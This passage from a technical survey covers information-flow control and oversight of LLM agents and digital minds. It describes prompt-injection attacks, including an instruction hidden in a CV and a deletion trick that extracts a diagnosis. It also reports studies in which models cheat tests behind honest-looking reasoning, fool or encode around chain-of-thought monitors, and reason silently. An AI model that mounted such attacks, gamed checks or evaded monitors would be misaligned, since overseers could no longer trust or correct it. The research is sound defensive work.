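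$$\mu_s(v) \le \omega(v) \ \text{ for all } s \text{ and } v, \qquad \sum_v \omega(v) \le 1$$

If the program always finishes, each $\mu_s$ adds up to 1 and so must equal $\omega$, which gives ordinary probabilistic noninterference. The noisy seller, which answers truthfully three times in four, fails the test because, for an offer of 4, $\omega$ would have to be at least 3/4 for both "accept" and "refuse". Those add up to at least 1.5, and the total cannot exceed 1. The test does pass a program that prints the same greeting for every price but stalls one time in ten when the price is 6.

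The 1.5 is the same sum of largest entries that gave the noisy reply's min-entropy capacity. By the theorem, that sum is at most 1 for runs that finish. Stalling adds one more possible view, which adds at most 1 to the sum, so someone who sees only the final result of one run learns at most 1 bit by this measure.

To find $\omega$, Garby and colleagues define another way to run programs, which returns a blank value as soon as a computation's label hides it from the observer. This version never uses the secret, so it behaves the same for every price, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the real program. This resembles Devriese and Piessens's method, which runs the public part of a program on a dummy secret, but here the blank run exists only in the proof.

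Garby and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem covers every program in LLMbda, including code that the model writes during a run. The proofs also cover the interpreter that calls the model, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified design. They represent the model only as a probability distribution over replies to a given conversation, so the theorem holds whether or not the model is honest or resists manipulation. The theorem does assume that every data source is part of the program, and it can protect only secrets that somebody has labeled.

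The bargaining agent needs an exception for its replies. LLMbda has an explicit command, `endorse`, for treating untrusted data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues prove that using it cannot leak a secret. They note that swapping the roles of secrecy and trust would give a declassification command, which could release secrets without weakening the protection against untrusted data. But the theorem gives no guarantee for whichever protection the programmer relaxes. For the seller, it would cover everything except the replies, which the owner most needs to control.

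### How the agent did on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent first debugs its plan on invented data, because an error message from real data would carry that data's labels into the next attempt. They paired each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks and ran every pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

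Two attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent had endorsed the file's contents, as the task required. Labels can't prevent this without blocking the task, since the genuine file and the fake one come from the same place.

The total overstates how well the labels were tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan before reading any untrusted data was normally enough to defeat it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks.

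Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves for the comparison, both with and without its policy checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, out of 48 runs for each entry.

| Agent | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | 75% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The LLMbda agent did about as well with its checks as CaMeL did without them. The margins of error are around 20 points or more, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Endorsement also explains part of the result, since the LLMbda agent's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2% when the researchers removed the command.

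### Measuring flow through the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each input contributed. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) make such estimates from the model's internals. Language models represent each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. GIF estimates how much the model's probabilities for the next token would change if a little random noise were added to the embeddings of one passage in the prompt. The more they would change, the more information flows from that passage.

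More exactly, let $U$ be the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\tau$, and let $Y$ be the next token. GIF aims to limit the mutual information between them, $I(U;Y)$, which is the Shannon leakage with the noise as the secret. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use the model's derivatives at the actual prompt. These give a set of sensitivities $\lambda_i$, one for each independent direction in which the noise could push the embeddings. The score is

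$$\text{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$$

They prove, again with a check in Lean, that

$$I(U;Y) \le \text{GIF} + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0$$

where the error term $o(\tau)$ shrinks faster than $\tau$ does.

In the main example, a hiring agent is instructed to recommend only candidates with at least five years' experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but has hidden an instruction in the CV to recommend them anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's instructions and 16 from the rest of the text. A monitor could take this as a sign that the applicant had controlled the decision.

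The theorem holds only for very small changes around one prompt, and a different secret is usually a larger change. Suppose a model plays the ordinary bargaining agent with a price of 3, and the buyer offers 4. The model is almost certain to accept, and nudging the embedding of "3" makes almost no difference, so the GIF score is close to zero. But replacing the 3 with a 6 would change the reply to a refusal, so the reply leaks 1 bit about the price.

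For the same reason, I think Štorek and colleagues go too far in saying that GIF can certify zero flow. In one of their cases, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that mentions a neighbor's name but leaves out the address, and the address scores zero. This is good evidence that the address had little effect on that comment, but it doesn't show that the agent would have written the same comment for every possible address. The score also depends on the amount of noise chosen, so the 82 bits don't count facts about the CV that a reader could recover.

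GIF has done better at finding suspicious passages. Štorek and colleagues tested it on six models and three benchmarks, with a scorer that already knew which tokens were malicious or private. They measured how often GIF gave a run with a violation a higher score than a run without one, where guessing would be right half the time. Using the 50 most influential tokens, GIF averaged 91% and 92% on two prompt-injection benchmarks and 75% on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents reveal private data. A rival method based on the model's attention scored 84%, 76% and 57% on the same three benchmarks.

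They also used GIF to pick out up to three passages for another language model to judge. The judges did about as well as when they read the whole record, and sometimes better. On the prompt-injection benchmarks, showing the judges one passage cut the number of tokens by 63% to 73%.

GIF needs access to a model's internals, but that model need not be the one under test. When Štorek and colleagues calculated the scores with a 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of the 120-billion-parameter model under test, the main accuracy score changed by at most 0.7 points. Monitoring can therefore take little compute. The result also suggests that the rankings depend mostly on the text rather than on anything peculiar to the larger model, so they may be weak evidence of what that model privately represents.

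### Ways forward after a blocked action

A label that can only become stricter eventually leaves an agent unable to continue. If a support agent reads a public web page, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and it can no longer update the company's database. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict labels but gives the agent approved ways to continue.

An APPA label states who may read a piece of data and how far to trust it. When the agent combines data, only people allowed to read every part may read the result, and the result takes the lowest trust level among the parts. Before each tool call, a monitor works out the label the call would produce. This catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A check based only on what the agent had read before the call would miss it.

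If the monitor blocks a call, it lists the available remedies. The agent may be able to complete a missing earlier step, run an approved transformation such as removing personal details, or get permission for that exact call from a person, a fixed rule or another model. It may also be able to open a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its labels. The branch reads the risky data and returns only an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as yes or no, to the main conversation.

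For the seller, a branch could read the price and return only whether it is at most 4, much as Rushby's downgrader would. But the fixed form limits only the size of the answer. A whole number from 1 to 8 is also a permitted form, and it would reveal the price. The policy must still specify who may read the answer and whether to trust it. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns authorized releases, not general noninterference.

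No attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs under APPA's protection, using three models and two benchmarks. Completion rates ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the agent's instructions. When the policies were left open, attacks succeeded in about 30% to 39.5% of runs on simulated company workflows. One protected agent completed 88% of these workflows, but only 35% after the researchers removed the list of remedies. Its attack rate stayed at zero, which suggests that the remedies mainly help the agent complete its work under the strict labels.

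The 1,320 runs reused just 44 task designs. The paper's comparison with FIDES is also weak evidence, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the company workflows tested, such as exactly who may receive a document.

### Letting a second model decide what to release

Labels and fixed forms are not enough to determine whether a particular sentence gives a secret away. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) leave that decision to a different language model from the one that talks to the outsider.

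They first showed why the agent shouldn't judge its own messages. In their main scenario, an agent knows a man's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife wants it. The agent has instructions to check identity and consent whenever somebody requests information. Instead of requesting it, she shares a page of true and false entries about him and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. Across 105 scenarios, this method extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items. Any criterion defined on the observer's view would count these deletions as a leak, since the page would look different if the facts were different.

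The FlowSeal defense uses ordinary code to intercept every outgoing message and edit, and to track which protected records the agent has read. If the agent tries to write to someone the owner hasn't approved, a separate model call receives the relevant records and the proposed output, and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Because the code runs this check, the outsider can't persuade the agent to skip it.

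Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The guarantee therefore depends on the checker's accuracy, which the proof does not establish. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to such designs because a model used as a guard has no precise specification to verify it against, and an attacker may find inputs that fool it.

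In tests, the checker was usually right. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items, depending on the attack, including 2.3% in the deletion attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defenses. These results depended heavily on the checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with one that approved everything, leakage in another attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. When they used one that blocked everything, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

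FlowSeal did worse when sharing was appropriate. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, the agent disclosed only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defenses, and it asked for consent less often. That would be a serious fault in a system that also had to keep an overseer informed.

The checker can also miss paraphrases, and it sometimes blocks a harmless message just because it mentions a record. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker might split one fact across several messages that each look safe. Each of the seller's replies likewise reveals at most one bit, but a few together reveal the price. The checker has instructions to block anything that confirms or denies a protected fact, so if it followed them strictly, it would block every informative reply from the seller.

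A person could make the decision instead. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which certain sensitive releases need human approval, and each approval covers one exact message to one recipient. The approval leaves the data's labels unchanged, so it doesn't authorize the next release. But a person who approves replies one at a time can also overlook what they reveal together.

### Goals and beliefs without labels

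These systems label data that software handles outside the model, such as documents, messages and tool results. A goal or belief may exist only in the model's weights, or in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The surrounding software doesn't give such a state a label of its own.

Suppose an owner fine-tunes a model to bargain with a reserve price of 6, and no document states the price. A buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the model replies "6". LLMbda treats the reply as public because the conversation contains only public text, so the program may send it. The theorem still holds because it compares runs that have different labeled inputs but the same model, and the price is part of the model. Cywiński and colleagues trained secrets of this kind into their models.

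The other methods have the same limitation. GIF measures the influence of a passage in the prompt while keeping the weights fixed, but no passage contains the price. FlowSeal's checker compares a message with registered records, which don't contain it either.

An owner could label everything the model writes as secret, but then the seller couldn't speak. To label more selectively, someone would have to find the weights or activations that hold the price and trace their effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that researchers might one day explain a model's internals as an algorithm, faithfully enough to apply information-flow control to it, and lists this as an open problem.

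It is simpler for the owner to keep a reserve price out of the model. Ordinary code can store the price in a labeled variable, compare it with each offer and pass on only what the policy allows. A digital person in one of Christiano's homes can't do this with their memories and wishes, because the program that produces their replies works directly on both.

Noninterference still has a meaning for such a mind, but testing it requires specifying what the person would be like with a different belief and everything else unchanged. That is easy for a number from 1 to 8, but there may be no single right answer for a belief that has shaped thousands of other memories.

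## Writing down what an overseer may infer

Most of the criteria so far set an upper limit on what an observer can infer. Oversight also needs a lower limit, the facts that an overseer must be able to find out. An agent whose outputs reveal nothing about its secret state satisfies every upper limit, but an overseer could never learn from those outputs whether that state breaks a rule. People who write about digital minds disagree about where to set both limits.

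### The case for private thought

*Secure homes for digital people* describes an ideal that includes much more than encrypted memory. A digital person would control every detail of a virtual home, decide whether and how to hear outsiders, and be able to pause for as long as they like. Their surroundings would be private, and nobody else could tamper with their mental state. Christiano wants these protections because whoever owns the hardware could otherwise abuse the person.

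Brain-reading devices have led lawyers to debate a similar right for humans. *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) explains that some treat mental privacy as part of the ordinary right to privacy, while others base it on freedom of thought. The choice matters because other interests can usually override privacy, whereas lawyers often call freedom of thought absolute. In practice, though, freedom of thought protects only some kinds of belief.

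Pasetto and colleagues write both rights as duties that other people owe to the right-holder, $a$. For freedom of thought, every other agent $b$ has the duty

$$O_{b \to a}\, \neg E_b\, \neg \Diamond B_a \varphi$$

Here $B_a\varphi$ means that $a$ believes $\varphi$, $\Diamond$ means "possibly", $E_b$ means that $b$ brings something about, and $O_{b\to a}$ marks a duty that $b$ owes to $a$. In words, $b$ must not make it impossible for $a$ to believe $\varphi$, which rules out force but not mere persuasion.

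For mental privacy, some party $c$, such as a company that holds brain data, has a duty concerning every other agent $b$:

$$O_{c \to a}\, E_c\, \Diamond E_a\, \neg \Diamond K_b B_a \varphi$$

$K_b$ means "$b$ knows that". The company must make it possible for $a$ to prevent $b$ from knowing that $a$ believes $\varphi$. Because $a$ controls access and may also choose to let $b$ know, this requirement is closer to declassification by the secret's owner than to noninterference. It also has opacity's weakness if knowledge means certainty, as it does in most logics of this kind, because an observer who is 99% sure of a belief doesn't know it.

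They tested the logic on an invented case. Alice uses a platform called Cerebra, which can infer her beliefs from brain signals. She believes this year is warmer than last year. She also believes that if this is true and last year was too cold, then climate change is acceptable. She has no opinion on whether last year was too cold. Cerebra is not allowed to force her beliefs about whether climate change is acceptable, but it uses its access to steer her into believing that last year was too cold. She then concludes for herself that climate change is acceptable.

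Pasetto and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to confirm that the story is consistent and that Alice's mental privacy fails. A checker that looks only for direct coercion on the protected belief would find nothing wrong. They assume that knowing Alice's beliefs lets Cerebra steer her, so the case doesn't show how easy such steering would be. It still gives a reason to limit even a well-meaning overseer, since access granted for checking one belief might help somebody change another.

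### Harms that happen inside a mind

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that some rules may have to apply to private thought. A sufficiently capable AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". The victims would have no way to call for help, and the abuse might never affect anything the AI said or did. Christiano's home, which would protect its occupant from abusive outsiders, would also hide anyone the occupant abused.

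They compare inspection to the work of services that protect children from abuse at home. Their proposed inspector is itself a digital mind, which gets full access to a computer, reports whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works.

The inspector needs full access, but everyone else sees only its report, so this is declassification with a single yes-or-no release. In Christiano's design, the inspector would have to run inside the home, because the operator outside never has the unencrypted state. An inspector that forgets its visits can't count them, so something else has to enforce any limit on how often it looks.

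Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it built a detailed model of that person's inner thoughts from their ordinary public behavior. An overseer that inferred more than its task required could do the same.

There are also ordinary reasons for a floor, since an agent may make mistakes or take actions nobody authorized, and whoever is responsible needs to notice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of this kind of scrutiny.

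### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have a second model read it for signs of misconduct. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this can help.

Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the written reasoning, $O$ the final output and $Y$ the attribute the monitor is looking for, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. They assume that $Y$ depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. An output monitor sees $X$ and $O$, a reasoning monitor sees $X$ and $Z$, and a prompt-only monitor sees just $X$. The uplift $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible reasoning monitor minus that of the best possible prompt-only monitor. They prove that

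$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the mutual information between the attribute and the reasoning once the prompt is known. The formula measures it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a monitor wants to predict whether the bargaining agent will accept an offer of 4. The prompt doesn't contain the reserve price, so a prompt-only monitor is right half the time. If the reasoning indicates the correct reply three times in four, it carries 0.189 bits, or 0.131 nats, about the reply. The upper bound on the uplift is then 51 percentage points, and the actual uplift is 25.

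With no mutual information there can be no uplift. But some mutual information between the reasoning and the output doesn't guarantee any, because the reasoning may concern the wrong part of the output. Anwar and colleagues show that what the reasoning reveals about the attribute is its total information about the output, less whatever it would add for someone who already knew the attribute:

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X) - I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$$

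The agent's reasoning might reveal that it will answer in French without indicating whether it will accept. The two terms on the right are then equal, so the reasoning doesn't help a monitor whose only task is to predict acceptance.

Even information about the right attribute may not improve the monitor's accuracy. The agent refuses an offer of 1 seven times in eight, so a monitor that always predicts refusal is right 87.5% of the time. Suppose the reasoning reveals whether the price is at most 2. If it is, the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse, and otherwise it always refuses. No strategy beats always predicting refusal, so the uplift is zero even though the reasoning carries 0.29 bits of information about the reply.

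Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why real monitors can also fall short of the best possible one. The information gap is a monitor's failure to predict the agent's actions from its reasoning, for example because the reasoning is in code. Elicitation error is a failure to recognize misconduct even when the monitor has predicted the agent's actions correctly. The information gap disappears if a copy of the agent acts as the monitor, which may explain an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in code was its own best monitor.

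Models also need written reasoning less than they did. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

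### Training models to keep their reasoning informative

Anwar and colleagues then tried to raise the floor by training. They used three kinds of task, each with a way to cheat. In the coding task, a program could pass by handling only the two tests shown to the model. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The third task was to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, and a trivial statement would pass because the checker checked only the syntax.

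The models had seven billion parameters, and so did the monitor, which read the prompt and the reasoning. Some models earned reward only for passing the task's checker. Others also earned reward when the monitor judged them honest. A third group earned an additional reward for reasoning that predicted their own answers. For an answer $o_i$ with reasoning $z_i$, this reward grew with

$$\log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

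where $\pi$ is the model's own probability and the $z_k$ are its reasoning from 16 attempts at the same problem. The score is high if an answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from a typical attempt. Computing it doesn't require anyone to label which answers are honest.

| Reward for | Coding: monitor right | Coding: cheating | Maths: monitor right | Maths: cheating | Lean: monitor right | Lean: cheating |
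|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 92% | 96% | 32% | 99% | 16% | 85% |
| Task and seeming honest | 28% | 72% | 6% | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| Both, plus informative reasoning | 89% | 12% | 94% | 1% | 51% | 26% |

When trained with only the task reward, the coding model cheated openly and the monitor usually noticed. The maths and Lean models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in the answer, although nothing rewarded them for fooling the monitor. Rewarding the models for seeming honest made the monitor much less accurate on all three tasks.

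The drop in cheating is better evidence for the third reward than the monitor's accuracy is. Once the maths model cheated only about 1% of the time, a monitor that called every answer honest would have been right about 99% of the time, more often than the actual monitor was. On the Lean task, calling every answer honest would have been right about 74% of the time, against 51% for the actual monitor. The high rates of cheating at the start were also partly artificial, because the researchers had trained the coding model on examples of cheating and given the maths model hints.

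Their method encourages reasoning that the model can use, but an overseer can't always read it. In another experiment, a smaller model earned reward for solving equations while making the monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the extra reward, it left out steps, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. With the extra reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs. In three others it partly succeeded at both aims, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the last run it encoded its reasoning, which scored highest on mutual information but ruined its answers. A model that was better at encoding its reasoning might earn the extra reward without writing anything the overseer could understand.

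### A policy for the bargaining agent

One policy can include both a ceiling and a floor. In an example not taken from the literature, the item costs 3 and an overseer enforces a rule against being willing to sell below cost. The overseer may learn whether the reserve price is below 3, and nothing else about it.

Let $f(s)$ be 1 if the price $s$ is below 3 and 0 otherwise, and let $\text{view}_O(s)$ be everything the overseer sees. For any two prices $s$ and $s'$, with the same public inputs, the ceiling is

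$$f(s) = f(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{view}_O(s) = \text{view}_O(s')$$

and the floor is

$$f(s) \ne f(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{view}_O(s) \ne \text{view}_O(s')$$

The ceiling is delimited release with $f$ as the only escape hatch. An agent that tells the overseer nothing satisfies it, so the policy also needs the floor. An agent that announces its exact price satisfies the floor but breaks the ceiling. Together, the ceiling and the floor require the overseer to distinguish exactly two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}.

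The agent can comply most simply by reporting to the overseer at the outset whether its price is below 3. If the overseer sees nothing else, its chance of guessing the exact price rises from 1/8 to 2/8, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. Both conditions compare pairs of runs, so the overseer can check them with two copies of the program, without knowing the real price.

For an agent that replies partly at random, the floor has to be stricter than a requirement that the two groups give different distributions of views. A report that is right 51% of the time would pass, though it is nearly useless. The owner and the overseer could instead agree on a minimum accuracy. Anwar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to find how much information a given accuracy requires. For a yes-or-no fact $Y$, a view $V$ and a target accuracy $\alpha$ of at least one half, the requirement is

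$$I(Y;V) \ge H(Y) - h(\alpha)$$

where $h(\alpha)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\alpha$. Before the report, the overseer has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether the price is below 3. To be right 95% of the time, the overseer needs a view that carries at least 0.525 bits about that fact. A view could carry that much and still miss the target, so the policy should state the accuracy itself.

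### When the overseer also sees a reply

Suppose a buyer offers 4, and the overseer sees the agent's reply as well as its report. The agent accepts if its price is at most 4, so the overseer can now separate {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}.

This breaks the ceiling, because the agent accepts the offer at a price of 3 and refuses it at 6, though both prices are at least 3. The overseer's chance of guessing the exact price is now 3/8, so leakage has risen from 1 bit to 1.585 bits. The floor still holds, because the report separates prices below 3 from the rest. In a deterministic system, showing the overseer more can never break the floor, and showing less can never break the ceiling.

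The owner could list the reply as a second permitted release, hide it from the overseer, or change how the agent bargains.

| Repair | Prices the overseer can separate | Leakage to the overseer | Prices at which an offer of 4 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the reply | 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 | 1.585 bits | 4 of 8 |
| Hide the reply | 1–2, 3–8 | 1 bit | 4 of 8 |
| Change the behavior | 1–2, 3–8 | 1 bit | 2 of 8 |

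By listing the reply, the owner accurately states what the overseer learns but gives up the promise to reveal nothing else. The listing also covers only this offer. If the next buyer offers 6, the owner has to list another release, and a policy that lists every reply eventually permits the overseer to learn the exact price.

Hiding the reply preserves both the ceiling and the sales. The buyer and the agent could encrypt their conversation, but the overseer would also have to be unable to see the delivery of the goods, the payment and anything else that shows whether a sale took place. The overseer could then no longer compare the agent's report with its conduct. A seller that reported a price of at least 3 and then sold for 2 would go undetected unless the overseer had verified the program in some other way.

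To keep the replies visible without exceeding the ceiling, the agent has to treat all prices in each group alike. It could act as though its price were 2 whenever the true price is 1 or 2, and 8 otherwise. An offer of 4 then succeeds only if the agent's price is below 3. The policy is meant to enforce the rule against selling below cost, but it has the perverse result that sellers who obey the rule lose every sale under 8, while those who break it lose almost nothing.

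Hiding the reply is therefore the best of these repairs if the overseer can verify the report and has no other reason to watch the sales. If the overseer must also investigate buyers' complaints, listing the replies needed for those investigations would be better.

### Who may ask, how often and when

The two conditions specify only what the overseer may learn, which is one of the four dimensions of declassification. A usable policy also has to specify the other three.

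The policy should identify the overseer and prevent them from also acting as a buyer. Anyone who can make offers sees what a buyer sees, and a few offers are enough to find the price. Overseers can also pool their answers. If one may ask whether the price is below 3 and another whether it is below 5, together they can place the price in one of the same three groups as before.

Enforcement can reveal the answer to other people. If the overseer shuts down every seller whose price is below 3, a buyer who sees a seller still trading after an inspection learns that its price is at least 3. The ceiling limits only what the overseer may learn, so the owner needs a separate policy for what the public may infer from the overseer's actions.

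Asking the same question twice reveals nothing new if the price stays the same and the report isn't random. But suppose the goods are perishable and everyone knows that the owner lowers the price by 1 each day. An overseer who asks daily will hear "not below 3" until the price reaches 2. If the first "below 3" comes on the fifth day, the price started at 6. Each starting price from 3 to 8 produces its first "below 3" on a different day, while 1 and 2 both produce it on the first day. There are seven possible views, so asking the one permitted question daily leaks 2.81 bits about the starting price.

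The owner could allow one question per item or require a complaint before each further question. Restoring the agent from a snapshot must not reset the count, so the count should be kept in something like Christiano's tamper-resistant device. With Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, the device would also have to count the inspections.

The best time for the report depends on what the overseer can do with it. A report before the first offer lets the overseer prevent a sale below cost, but a buyer who gets hold of it can bargain harder. A report after the sale does less damage if it leaks, but it comes too late for the overseer to prevent a bad sale. The owner might accept an early report if the overseer had to keep it secret until the item was sold.

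### When nobody agrees on the forbidden fact

This policy is possible because everyone agrees on what "below 3" means. The function $f$ classifies each price as below 3 or not, and both the ceiling and the floor depend on it. Nobody has such a function for mind crime. Bostrom and Shulman note considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status.

Their example of a digital actor shows how hard the line would be to draw. It would be permissible for a contented actor to play a character in pain, but wrong for its "method acting" to create an inner model of the character that itself suffered. The audience could see the same performance in both cases. An inspector with full access would see the computation behind it, but would still need a test for whether that computation suffers.

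If the overseer writes the policy with a working test, $g$, in place of $f$, the agent can comply perfectly and the policy would still expose innocent thoughts that fail the test. It would also miss abuse that passes the test, and the ceiling would forbid the agent from revealing anything that might bring the mistake to light. Publishing the inspector's code would show everyone which test it uses, but not whether the test is right.

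Anwar and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by defining the attribute in terms of the prompt and the output. They say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of its situation. The analysis would not cover abuse that never affected an output.

A policy can tolerate some disagreement if people agree on the clear cases. Suppose they dispute whether the item costs 3 or 5. Prices of 1 and 2 are below cost either way, and prices from 5 to 8 are not. The floor could require different views for those two groups and leave 3 and 4 open. If the agent reported "disputed" for 3 and 4, a person could look into those cases, but the overseer would learn the same three groups that violated the original ceiling. An extra 0.585 bits of the owner's information would leak.

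This doesn't help if people disagree about whether any computation can suffer, because there may then be no clear cases of abuse to start from. Even an agreed definition might not be enough, because the overseer would still have to match the definition's terms to the mind's weights or activations, where nobody has labeled which numbers represent a price, a belief or an imagined person.
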